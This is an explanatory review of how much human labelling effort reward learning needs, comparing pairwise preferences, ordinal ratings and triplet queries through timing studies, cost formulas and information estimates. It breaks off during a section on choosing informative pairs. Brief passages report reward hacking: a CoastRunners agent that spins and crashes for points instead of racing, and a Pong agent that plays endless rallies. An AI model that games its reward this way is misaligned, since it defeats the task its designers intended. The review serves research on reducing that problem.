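# The human labelling cost of reward learning: pairwise preferences, ordinal categories and triplet queries

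## The three kinds of question and how a reward is learned from the answers

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a simulated body learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, though many algorithms count later rewards for slightly less. The reward therefore defines the task. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the environment fixes the states, the actions and the physics, but somebody has to supply the reward.

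Writing a reward function by hand is hard. The standard reward for a simulated walker adds terms for staying upright and moving forward to a penalty for control effort, and the designer has to balance them. For a household robot, it is not clear what the terms would be. Agents also exploit the designer's mistakes, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which the agent earned the most reward by spinning in a circle, on fire and crashing into other boats, instead of finishing the race.

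People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a formula for it. One way to learn a reward from them is to infer it from their demonstrations of the task. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several problems with this: it needs someone who can do the task well, the agent struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging what the agent did is usually much easier than doing it, so the alternative is to collect judgements and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour and replaces the hand-written reward.

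### The learning loop

The raw material is a trajectory, a recorded stretch of the agent's behaviour, or a segment, a short piece of one. An annotator usually sees it as a video clip. One question put to the annotator is a query, and the answer is a label. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, describe the usual loop in four steps:

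1. The policy acts for a while, at first more or less at random, and the system records what happens.
2. The system picks some of the recorded behaviour and puts queries about it to an annotator.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels so far, until its scores predict them reasonably well.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, produces new behaviour, and the loop returns to the second step.

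In their own experiments, each policy trained for 500,000 steps. Labels arrived in ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart, with 100 labelled pairs per round, for a total of 1,000 labels. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses both the online version and an offline one, in which annotators label a fixed set of trajectories once, the reward model trains on those labels, and the policy then trains with no further questions.

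A reward model is ultimately judged by downstream performance, meaning how well the resulting policy does the real task. Checking whether the model ranks unseen clips correctly takes far less work but can mislead. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, found that some reward models ranked unseen clips better than others did but trained much worse policies.

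### Four clips, three questions

For example, in that study's simulated task, an agent has to push three blocks into a pink goal zone, and its body is either a stick (short, medium or long) or a gripper. Suppose there are four clips. The agent gets all three blocks into the zone in clip A, two in B and one in C, and in D it wanders about without moving any.

For a pairwise preference, the annotator watches two clips and says which is the better example of the task. Shown A and C, she picks A. Interfaces differ in which other answers they allow. Metcalf and colleagues gave their participants four buttons: the first clip, the second clip, both equally good, or "cannot tell". Four clips make six pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of clips, so in practice annotators see only a sample of them.

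For an ordinal category, the annotator watches one clip and places it in one of several ordered classes. With the classes bad, fair and good, she might call A good, B fair, and both C and D bad. Because C and D share a class, the labels don't show that C was better. A pairwise query on C and D would have shown that, but not that both were bad. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate single clips of one to two seconds in this way. Their method allows two or more classes; with five, the labels could run from "very bad" to "very good".

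A triplet query shows the annotator three clips, but the term covers two different tasks. In one, she ranks the clips, so given A, B and D she answers A, then B, then D. In the other, she picks the two that are most alike, which here would probably be A and B. A similarity answer contains no judgement of quality (C and D might be alike too), so it can only shape how a model represents behaviour. Information about what counts as good has to come from another source, such as pictures of the finished task. Mattson and colleagues collected rankings but used them like similarity answers, to learn a representation, and then scored behaviour by its distance from known goal states.

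The word "ordinal" can describe two different labels in this literature, which causes some confusion. One is the category just described, which belongs to a single trajectory. The other is a graded comparison, in which the annotator says that A is slightly better or much better than B. Kharyal and colleagues describe earlier work in which such "scaled preferences", ranging from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", did better than plain two-way choices. A graded comparison still requires watching two clips, and it doesn't show whether either is any good. From here on, "ordinal category" means the class given to a single trajectory, and a graded comparison counts as a richer kind of pairwise preference.

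### From a preference to a reward

The reward model has to assign a number to every step of behaviour, while the annotator only ever said "A". The bridge between the two is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items on the basis of paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward model's score of the state and action at step $t$, and $\hat R(A)$ for the sum of those scores over clip A, that is, its predicted return. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

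$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}.$$

If the predicted returns are 2 for A and 1 for the other option, the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73.

Training compares this prediction with the actual label $y$, which is 1 if she chose A, 0 if she chose B, and 0.5 if she called it a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one label is

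$$L = -\left[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\right],$$

and the reward model's parameters move in whatever direction lowers the average of $L$ over all the labels. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two returns is simply $P(A \succ B) - y$. So the expected answer widens the gap with a force of 0.27, whereas the surprising answer narrows it with a force of 0.73. A tie also narrows it, more gently, at 0.23.

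The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons alone can't establish how high a return must be to count as good. Each label also covers a whole clip, so it takes many labels to infer which steps deserved the credit.

The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up independent scores for its moments. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) doubt this because people watch a clip in order, forget parts of it, and can let what they saw early on affect how they judge what comes later. They propose a reward model with a memory that accumulates over the clip. They tested it only on labels generated by a program, so their results don't show how often the simple sum misrepresents the judgements of real annotators.

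Ratings and triplets train the same kind of scoring function as pairwise preferences, but with different losses. A typical rating loss is lower when the predicted return falls within the range for the chosen category. Triplet losses use either an ordering of three clips or the distances between them.

### Simulated annotators

In most experiments on these methods, a program answers the queries instead of a person. Standard simulated tasks come with a hand-written reward, which researchers hide from the agent and let the program use. For a pair, the program picks the clip with the higher true return. For a rating, White and colleagues had it divide the range of possible returns into equal bands and report the clip's band. For a triplet, Mattson and colleagues had it put the three clips in order. They scored clips by average reward per step rather than total reward, because the long-stick agent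 finishes sooner and its clips are shorter.

Researchers use simulated annotators because they are faster and cheaper than people. In Muslimani and Taylor's human study, a trial in a single environment took each participant 1 to 1.5 hours, for a budget of 40 or 48 preferences per algorithm. Metcalf and colleagues had 50 people judge each pair, and their 2,033 participants gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 answers for three tasks. A program does the same work almost instantly, and because the true reward is known, researchers can measure exactly how good the final policy is. However, a program answers queries in every format with equal ease. Researchers choosing between formats can therefore use these experiments to count queries, but not to measure how slow or tiring each query would be for a person.

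A program that always picks the higher return is also too accurate to be realistic. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that uses simulated annotators with flaws. The main flaw is noise, which is controlled by a constant $\beta$ that multiplies the returns in the Bradley–Terry formula. For returns of 2 and 1, the better clip wins half the time at $\beta = 0$, 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and always as $\beta$ grows very large. Other simulated annotators flip 10% of their answers, declare a tie when the returns are close, skip the query when both clips are bad, or give more weight to the end of the clip. Two leading algorithms coped fairly well with ties and skips, which worked better than always forcing a choice on a hard four-legged walking task. Noise and mistaken answers often hurt both algorithms badly. An annotator who declares a tie therefore seems to do much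 less harm than one who guesses.

### How people's answers differ

Real annotators often call a pair a tie. In the first round of labelling in the study by Metcalf and colleagues, the program never gave a tie, while the crowd gave many and expressed only a weak preference on most pairs. With ratings, the differences come more from personal standards. Kharyal and colleagues let eight people choose how many classes to use when rating clips of two simulated robots, and they used anywhere from 4 to 12. Some put just one trajectory in a class, which leaves the reward model very little to learn that class from. The eight also frequently gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, which a program with fixed bands does only near a boundary.

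Metcalf and colleagues give the most detailed answer to the more important question of whether this affects the final policy. They trained policies on three tasks for a simulated walker, once from the crowd's majority vote and once from the program's labels. The returns below are fractions of the return that a policy trained directly on the true reward achieved over the same steps, so 1.0 means the two were equal.

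| Task | Crowd and program gave the same label (first round) | Return after one round: crowd / program | Return after the last round: crowd / program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

People did better at the start, when the clips showed mostly aimless flailing, and worse at the end, when the agent was already close to the target behaviour. Metcalf and colleagues put the early advantage down to ties, and the late deficit to the difficulty of telling good clips from slightly better ones. Agreement on individual labels turned out to be a poor guide: running had the lowest match and the smallest early gap. (Part of the mismatch must be ties, since a program that never declares one can't match them.)

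These numbers may understate how well human labels work, because policies were scored with the same hand-written reward that generated the program's labels. A policy that pleased people in some way the formula ignores would get no credit for it. The numbers may also overstate how well human labels would work for a project that can afford only one answer per query, because each human label here was a majority vote of 50 and single answers are likely to be noisier.

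Other comparisons are mixed. With ratings, Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between policies trained on human and on simulated labels, and Muslimani and Taylor's method gave consistent results with human and simulated teachers on a pole-balancing task. Both studies were small, with 8 and 16 participants. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that two methods did about as well with simulated annotators as with people, but a third did much worse with the simulated ones. This uneven effect is more worrying than a uniform drop because the choice of annotator can change which method looks best.

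Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm with people other than their own authors. Of those that had, only 41% included any non-experts, which is at most about one in five of all the studies surveyed.

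## What one answer costs and how much it can tell

A program answers any query at once, so only studies that timed people can put a price on a label. It helps to split that price into parts first. Suppose a project has $N$ queries and $m$ people answer each one. Every query shows $c$ clips, each clip takes $v$ seconds to watch, and the decision takes another $d$ seconds. If $K$ annotators each need $t$ seconds of training, the labelling cost in seconds is

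$$T = N\,m\,(c\,v + d) + K\,t.$$

Suppose there are 500 queries, with clips of five seconds. Three of five annotators answer each query, and each annotator gets ten minutes of training. Deciding on a category or a pair takes three seconds, and deciding how to rank three clips takes six. These values are only illustrative. The pay is 12 dollars an hour, the rate at which Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) recruited annotators online in *Same Words, Different Judgments*.

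| Format | Clips per query | Time per answer | Answering time | With training | Pay in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal category | 1 | 8 s | 3 h 20 min | 4 h 10 min | 50 |
| Pairwise preference | 2 | 13 s | 5 h 25 min | 6 h 15 min | 75 |
| Ranking of three | 3 | 21 s | 8 h 45 min | 9 h 35 min | 115 |

The formula also gives the condition under which a comparison is quicker than a rating. A pair takes $2v + d_{\text{pair}}$ and a rating takes $v + d_{\text{rating}}$, so the pair wins only if

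$$d_{\text{rating}} - d_{\text{pair}} > v.$$

Comparing two clips is quicker than rating one only if it saves more decision time than the second clip takes to watch. With five-second clips and a three-second choice, pairs are quicker only if a rating decision takes more than eight seconds. With still pictures, the viewing time $v$ is little more than a glance, so pairs are much more likely to be quicker. Playing two videos side by side also reduces the extra viewing time, at least if the annotator can follow both at once.

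### Half an hour of each format

White and colleagues timed ratings and preferences on the same simulated robots. They recruited 20 people with no experience of the tasks. Seven taught a cheetah robot to run to the right as fast as possible, seven taught a swimming robot, and six taught a hopping robot to do a backflip, which the robot's standard reward doesn't describe. After watching sample videos of good and bad behaviour, each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, with the order of the two sessions randomised and a ten-minute break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The ratings had only two classes, so every answer in either format was a choice between two options.

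On average, people gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 preferences, so a rating took about 4.3 seconds and a preference 6.9. On the cheetah task, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, which the study attributes mainly to pairs of very similar clips. The swimmer and hopper tasks had somewhat more complicated goals, which made ratings harder to give, but ratings were still quicker than preferences.

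Comparisons took 2.6 seconds longer per answer, but the second clip lasted only one to two seconds. If people watched each clip once, one after the other, they also took 0.6 to 1.6 seconds longer to decide. On these tasks, comparing seems to have added both watching time and decision time.

The questionnaire results mostly match the timing results. People found pairwise preferences more demanding and difficult than ratings, felt more insecure and discouraged while giving them, and thought they had done the task more successfully with ratings. But as a group they favoured neither format when asked which they liked, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

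Ratings were faster to give, and on the cheetah and the swimmer, policies trained from them also did about as well as those trained from preferences, or better, measured by the standard reward. The cheetah results were close on average, although one person's ratings produced a policy that ended with a reward below -10, while every other run ended above zero and usually above 20. White and colleagues also plotted only the three best participants for each task, and ratings did better on both. That comparison deserves little weight, because the results of people selected for doing well are weak evidence about an ordinary annotator. One of the researchers, acting as an expert, also got better policies from ratings, but with only one run per format and task. The team judged the backflip by watching videos of the learned behaviour. Both formats produced a backflip, and the team thought the best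 one from ratings was closer to what they had wanted.

Giving both formats the same half-hour is a fair test of cost, but it mixes the speed of an answer with its value. On the cheetah, people gave more than twice as many ratings as preferences, yet the policies came out about equal. A single preference may therefore have taught the reward model more than a single rating did. (The one failed run drags down the average for ratings, though, and the later labels may have added little in either format.)

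### Watching time and decision time

Other studies have found comparisons as fast as ratings or much faster, and watching time explains part of the disagreement. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons analysed 144 people, half of whom judged videos of a lunar lander and half still images with one-word captions. On the videos, choosing the better of two took significantly longer than giving one a thumbs up or down, and people said it took more mental effort. On the images, where a pair meant two captions for a single picture, the difference in time was not significant. The gap probably appeared only with video because comparing meant watching a second one. The number of rating options can't explain it, because the rating was thumbs up or down in both halves.

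For paintings, comparisons were faster than ratings, the opposite of the result for robot clips. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) measured 10.71 seconds per comparison and 27.28 per direct rating. The times were 13.89 and 25.32 seconds for abstract paintings, and 7.53 and 29.23 for representational ones. Seeing a painting takes little time, but placing it on a scale from 1 to 10 takes much longer than picking one of two.

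The size of that gap is doubtful, however. The researchers dropped participants who gave constant responses, which left only five people, each of whom had judged ten paintings and ten pairs. Participants scored each painting for both beauty and liking, and the rating time seems to cover both scores. It is unclear from the paper whether the comparison time covers one choice or two. If it covers one, it should be measured against the time for one score, 13.6 seconds, and comparisons were only about 21% faster instead of 61%.

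Image captions fall in between. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people took an average of 10.16 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted its image on a five-point scale. They took 9.45 seconds to choose between two image-caption pairs and 9.52 to choose between two captions for one image. Minni and colleagues concede that this advantage isn't significant but still count it as support for comparisons, because a comparison involves about twice as much reading. Their reasoning is sound for decision time. If reading takes $r$ seconds per caption, people must have decided $r + 0.7$ seconds faster in the comparison. But annotators are also paid for reading, so decision time saved saves no money when extra reading offsets it. The measured advantage also depends heavily on one slow participant, without whom all three averages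 lie between 8.9 and 9.1 seconds.

The clearest evidence on watching time comes from Broukhim and colleagues, who gave people the same chatbot replies as either text or speech. Participants scored two replies on a slider and then said which they preferred. A trial took 79 seconds with text and 136 with audio, though both groups found the task about equally difficult. Speech, like video, plays at a fixed pace, whereas a reader can skim. Clip length may understate the time a comparison takes, because in 23% of the audio trials the listener went back to the first reply after hearing the second.

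| Study | Material and rating scale | One rating | One comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Robot clips, two classes | 4.3 s | 6.9 s |
| Koppol and colleagues | Lander videos, thumbs up or down | Shorter | Longer |
| Minni and colleagues | Image captions, 1 to 5 | 10.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Bethi and colleagues | Paintings, 1 to 10 | 27.3 s | 10.7 s |

Watching time is only part of the explanation, because the rating scales changed along with the material. Both video studies in the table used two classes, while both studies of still material used five or more. Rating a robot clip on a five-point scale would presumably take longer than 4.3 seconds, but these studies don't show how much longer. A project that plans to use five classes should time a few dozen answers of each kind on its own clips before choosing a format.

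A query about three clips requires at least three viewings, unless the clips play together, and the decision time is harder to predict. In related evidence from *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators first picked the best of five summaries, and later ranked as many of the top summaries as they chose. Ranking took longer, but it also came with a new interface for highlighting words, so some of the extra time may have gone on learning it. The six-second decision in the worked example therefore remains an assumption, and a project considering triplets should time the decision first.

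### Effort, practice and training

People may become less careful during long labelling sessions. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 42 people to compare videos of a robot arm picking up cans and placing them in bins. Each person judged 105 different pairs, plus ten repeats to check whether their answers stayed the same. Half used a plain interface that showed two videos side by side. The other half used one that chose the order of the pairs, marked key moments such as collisions, showed how unusual each clip was, and reminded people to take a break when their answers became inconsistent.

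With the plain interface, people took 11.7 seconds a pair (1,350 seconds in total) and gave the same answer to 79% of the repeated pairs. With the aids, they took 16.3 seconds a pair (1,877 in total) and gave the same answer to 89%. Both groups reported similar mental load, at 3.28 and 3.00 on a seven-point scale. Their confidence didn't differ significantly either, even though the plain-interface group was less consistent, so asking annotators how sure they feel is a poor substitute for repeating some queries.

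Time per pair fell as people went on. Broukhim and colleagues saw the same with chatbot replies. Their participants' ratings stayed stable as they sped up, which suggests practice more than carelessness. A pilot that times only the first few answers will therefore overestimate the time per answer. It may also collect answers that the annotator would later change. In a preliminary study by Lyu and colleagues, one participant began by treating a knocked-over can as a serious failure, then saw that the robot could pick up a fallen can and changed his priorities. Showing annotators a wide range of clips before they start should prevent some of this, though it would increase $t$.

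Training annotators can take substantial time. In the main study, a full session lasted 90 to 120 minutes, though people using the plain interface spent only about 22 minutes on the labels. Much of the rest went on research tasks that an ordinary project wouldn't need, such as a survey and an interview, but some went on instructions and loading the videos. If each annotator gives only a few dozen answers, the time spent on training and setup can outweigh the difference between formats.

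People don't always prefer the easier format. In the study by Koppol and colleagues, the lander participants found comparing two videos harder than judging one and felt less confident doing it, yet as a group they ranked comparing above thumbs up or down. People who find a task too easy may well get bored. Measured time is probably the better guide for a short project, but those running a long one should also watch for boredom.

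### Agreement and the number of annotators

If two annotators often disagree about the same clips, either some of their answers are noise or they want different things. To compare the formats fairly, Minni and colleagues converted each person's ratings into pairs, left out ties, and measured how often two annotators agreed. Annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs made from ratings, 90% of the direct choices between two captions for one image, and 95% of the choices between different images with captions.

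The 95% figure is partly a result of easy questions, since the options differed by an average of 2.57 points on the five-point scale. The 90% figure is better evidence for comparisons, because those captions differed by only 1.16 points, while the ten rated items differ by about 1.4 on average across all possible pairs. People agreed more when they compared directly, even though the options were closer. Leaving out ties also favours ratings, since tied items are often the hardest to separate.

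Bethi and colleagues found the reverse with paintings, where the correlation between annotators was about 30% lower for comparisons than for ratings. But each figure is based on five comparisons, so changing one answer shifts the agreement between two people by 20 percentage points. Taste in art also varies more than opinions about whether a caption is accurate. Neither study is large enough to show that one format is generally more consistent.

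Asking annotators for a fuller ranking may reduce agreement between them. Gooding and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.59 when annotators picked the best summary and 0.46 when they ranked several. The ranking score rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so unfamiliarity with the new interface explains at least part of the drop.

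Repeats can make a label more reliable, and Broukhim and colleagues measured how many it takes. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items instead of from the annotators or chance. For one annotator's score it was 0.24 with text and 0.31 with audio. If $\rho$ is that figure, averaging $k$ annotators raises it to

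$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}.$$

Three annotators give a reliability of 0.49 for text and 0.58 for audio, and four give 0.56 and 0.64. With about nine per item, the study reached 0.74 and 0.81. On the scale it used, reliability is poor with one annotator and moderate with three or four. With nine, it is good for audio and nearly good for text. Since $m$ multiplies the whole answering time, good reliability takes about nine times as long as a single set of labels.

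These were opinions about chatbot replies, on which people can reasonably differ. Judging whether a robot grasped a can or dropped it should take fewer annotators. The number needed also varied within this study. When an AI model had given two replies clearly different scores, a single person's rating matched the panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts. When the model's scores were close, it matched on only 49–52%, no better than guessing. Broukhim and colleagues propose two annotators for the clear prompts and three for the others. A reward model's predictions might sort robot clips in the same way, but that would need testing.

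### How much one answer can tell

An answer chosen from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, and it carries that much only when all the options are equally likely. The limit for a yes/no question is therefore one bit. For a triplet query, the limit depends on the question. Asking which of two clips is more like a reference clip has two possible answers, so the limit is again one bit. Asking which two of three clips are most alike has three possible answers (about 1.6 bits), and asking for a ranking of all three has six (about 2.6 bits).

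Errors reduce these amounts by more than one might expect. If a proportion $e$ of yes/no answers is wrong, each answer carries

$$1 + e \log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. At $e = 0.1$ this is 0.53, so one wrong answer in ten destroys nearly half the information, because the learner can't tell which answers are the wrong ones. The table applies the same error rate to every format and assumes that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other options.

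| Query | Possible answers | Bits with no errors | Bits with 10% errors | Error-free bits per clip watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Which of two is more like a reference | 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Which two of three are most alike | 3 | 1.58 | 1.02 | 0.53 |
| Ranking of three | 6 | 2.58 | 1.88 | 0.86 |
| One of five categories | 5 | 2.32 | 1.65 | 2.32 |

A five-category rating carries 2.32 bits only if annotators use all five categories equally often, so that figure overstates its advantage over other query types per clip watched. As the agent improves, most clips may fall into one category, and White and colleagues list this imbalance as a limitation of ratings. With 80% of clips in one category and 5% in each of the others, a rating carries at most 1.12 bits. A comparison between two clips from the crowded category could still carry up to one bit.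 More options also give annotators more chances to be wrong, and part of a rating reflects the annotator's personal standard rather than the clip.

How often real annotators repeat their own answers gives a rough estimate of their error rates. If people err independently each time, a repeat rate of 79% implies that about 12% of answers are wrong, and 89% implies about 6%. For the two interfaces that Lyu and colleagues tested, these error rates correspond to 0.47 and 0.68 bits per answer. Because decisions took longer with the more ​reliable interface, both yield about 2.5 bits a minute. So the aids made each label better but did little to increase the information gathered per minute. They would be useful mainly when clips are scarce or when each label has to be trustworthy on its own. This estimate ignores ties and mistakes that a person makes the same way both times.

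The same arithmetic applies to asking several people the same query. Gooding and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three labellers raised the figure to 77%. Agreement of 72% implies that about 17% of answers are wrong, so each answer carries 0.35 bits. A majority label from three people would carry about 0.6 bits, whereas three single answers to different queries could carry up to 1.04 in total. New queries are therefore usually a better use of a training budget, provided that the reward model can tolerate noise. Repeating queries makes more sense for a test set, where a wrong label makes a good model look bad.

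### Ranking 100 trajectories

A hundred trajectories have $100!$ possible orders, and $\log_2 100!$ is about 524.8, so a full ranking needs at least 525 yes/no comparisons, or 1,050 viewings, even if every answer is correct and each question is chosen optimally from the earlier answers. With queries that rank three trajectories, it would need at least 204 queries, or 612 viewings.

Sorting the same trajectories into five categories takes only 100 viewings, but it yields at most 232 bits, which is too few for a full ranking. If each category ends up with exactly 20 trajectories, ordering them within the categories would take at least another 306 comparisons. Whether the missing order matters depends on the task. A reward model has to separate good behaviour from bad everywhere, but it may not need to rank two very bad trajectories correctly.

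Category ratings also imply an order for many pairs. With 20 clips in each of five classes, there are ten ways to choose two classes and 400 pairs across each, so 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs are ordered. These 4,000 preferences are not independent, since they all follow from the same 100 ratings, which carry at most 232 bits in total. If an annotator mistakenly puts a clip from the bottom class in the top class, that reverses 60 pairs, hides the order of 20 more, and creates an order for 19 pairs that should have been ties, whereas a mistaken answer to a pairwise query affects only one pair.

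A project should therefore judge how much data it has by counting ratings, not derived pairs. It should also split training and test data by trajectory, because otherwise the same mistaken rating can appear in both sets. Differences in annotators' standards can also make pairs unreliable. If five annotators each rate 20 of the clips, spread evenly over the classes, only 800 pairs compare clips rated by the same person. The other 3,200 are reliable only if different annotators mean the same thing by "good".

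Category labels also yield triplets. Of the 161,700 possible sets of three clips, 80,000 contain clips from three different classes, which gives a full ranking. Another 76,000 have two clips in one class and the third elsewhere. One could treat the two clips in the same class as the most alike, but only in quality, since two good clips may look very different. A ranking of three clips implies three pairwise preferences. It carries 2.58 bits instead of three because two of the eight combinations of answers are circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) and no ranking can produce them.

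Experiments also indicate that derived pairs don't add information. Bethi and colleagues trained one model directly on painting scores and another on pairs derived from those scores, and the pair-trained model always did slightly worse. For representational paintings, it came within 5–10% of the score-trained model once it had about ten comparisons per painting, by which point its gains had mostly levelled off. On their timings, five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take about 38 hours, and ten comparisons per painting about 30. Each comparison took 61% less time than a rating, but getting nearly the same result with comparisons would save only 21% of the total time. With captions, Minni and colleagues didn't need extra labels. Their comparison model reached a Kendall's tau of 0.804 from as many labels as the rating model, which reached 0.812.

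### When a comparison tells more than a score

Counting bits leaves out how precisely an answer measures quality. Suppose the aim is to estimate the gap in quality between two clips from $n$ answers, using the units of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of 1 means that the annotator picks the better clip 73% of the time. If $p$ is the chance of picking the first clip, then for large $n$ the variance of the estimate from comparisons is about

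$$\frac{1}{n\,p\,(1-p)},$$

which is $4/n$ when the clips are equally good. With ratings, half the answers go to each clip. If a rating has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the same units, the variance is $4\sigma^2/n$.

Answer for answer, ratings measure the gap better than comparisons only if their error $\sigma$ is below 1. But at the rates measured by White and colleagues, people give 1.61 ratings in the time of one preference, so ratings are more informative for the time spent up to a $\sigma$ of about 1.27. Momentary slips, coarse categories and differences between annotators' standards all add to $\sigma$.

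Comparisons lose much of their precision when the clips differ greatly in quality. At $p = 0.9$ the variance rises from $4/n$ to about $11/n$, while the variance for ratings stays the same. The cheetah participants were slowest when the clips were similar in quality, which is also when comparisons are most precise.

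## Collecting pairwise preferences

Because the most precise comparisons are also the slowest, researchers collecting preferences have to consider which pairs to show as well as how many. Most attempts to reduce labelling effort involve either choosing pairs more carefully or deriving more than one pairwise preference from each answer.

### The standard procedure

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure that later work on this format adapts. It fills in the general learning loop as follows:

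1. The agent acts, and the system cuts the recordings into clips of one to two seconds. The first clips come from an untrained policy.
2. The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps the ones on which several reward models disagree most.
3. An annotator watches both clips, then picks one, calls them equally good, or says that she can't compare them. The system throws away pairs that she can't compare.
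4. Three reward models train on the labels, each on its own random resample, and the system averages their scores.
5. The policy trains on the average and produces new clips. The system asks fewer questions as training goes on: after twice as many steps, it asks about half as often.

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula for their reward models, but assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. A predicted probability of $P$ therefore becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, which never falls below 5%, so the loss from one answer can't exceed $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3. Without this limit, one slip on an obvious pair could outweigh many correct answers.

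They also experimented with clip length. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed time to understand what was happening in very short clips, so the team used the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

The fifth step matters a great deal because, in tests with simulated annotators, collecting every label at the start of training led to poor policies. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. The early clips did not include behaviour that the policy developed later, so the reward model had no labels for it. Annotators also have to keep pace with the agent's training. When contractors labelled in bursts, many of their labels could fall on a narrow range of behaviour, which may be one reason human labels did somewhat worse than simulated ones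 on most of the Atari games.

### Label counts since 2017

Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. With 700 human labels per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, but each result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the tasks. Results were less even on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 labels each. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's score with a comparable algorithm.

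On most of the games, human labels were less useful than simulated ones, and agents often did about as well with human labels as with 40% fewer simulated labels. Human labelling was still cheap. The team estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues taught a hopping robot to do backflips with 900 preferences, which they gave themselves in under an hour. In the closest later comparison, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) taught the same robot a double backflip with 1,032 preferences, which they gave themselves in 34 minutes. Their interface produces several preferences from one judgement, so the feedback took less time even though it included more preferences.

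Some studies ask people far fewer questions. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked only six per task, but their reward model only had to learn the weights of four or five features that the researchers had already chosen, such as the length of a path and how much of it crossed asphalt.

| Study | Task | Preferences | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 per task | 35–60 min |
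| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 per game | About 5 h |
| Christiano and colleagues | Hopper backflip | 900 | Under 1 h |
| White and colleagues | Cheetah, swimmer, hopper | About 260 per person | 30 min |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Simulated walker | 1,000 per task, 50 people per pair | Not comparable |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Hopper double backflip | 1,032 | 34 min |
| Tung and colleagues | Tabletop and delivery robots | 6 per task | A few minutes at most |

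These studies didn't train to the same standard, so the table can't show a trend in efficiency. It does suggest that a neural network still needs a few hundred to a thousand preferences to learn a simulated movement from scratch. Harder tasks can take many more, as in the block-pushing study by Mattson and colleagues, which had a run with 5,000. The methods that used the fewest preferences started from some extra knowledge. Muslimani and Taylor used 40 or 48 preferences, along with low-quality data that needed no human labels.

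### Choosing informative pairs

If every reward model already predicts that the annotator will choose clip A, her answer will probably add little information. Active selection picks pairs whose answers are expected to add more. The simplest way to find them is to measure how much the models disagree. If a fraction $p$ of the models predict A and the rest predict B, the score is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when they all agree and highest when they split evenly.

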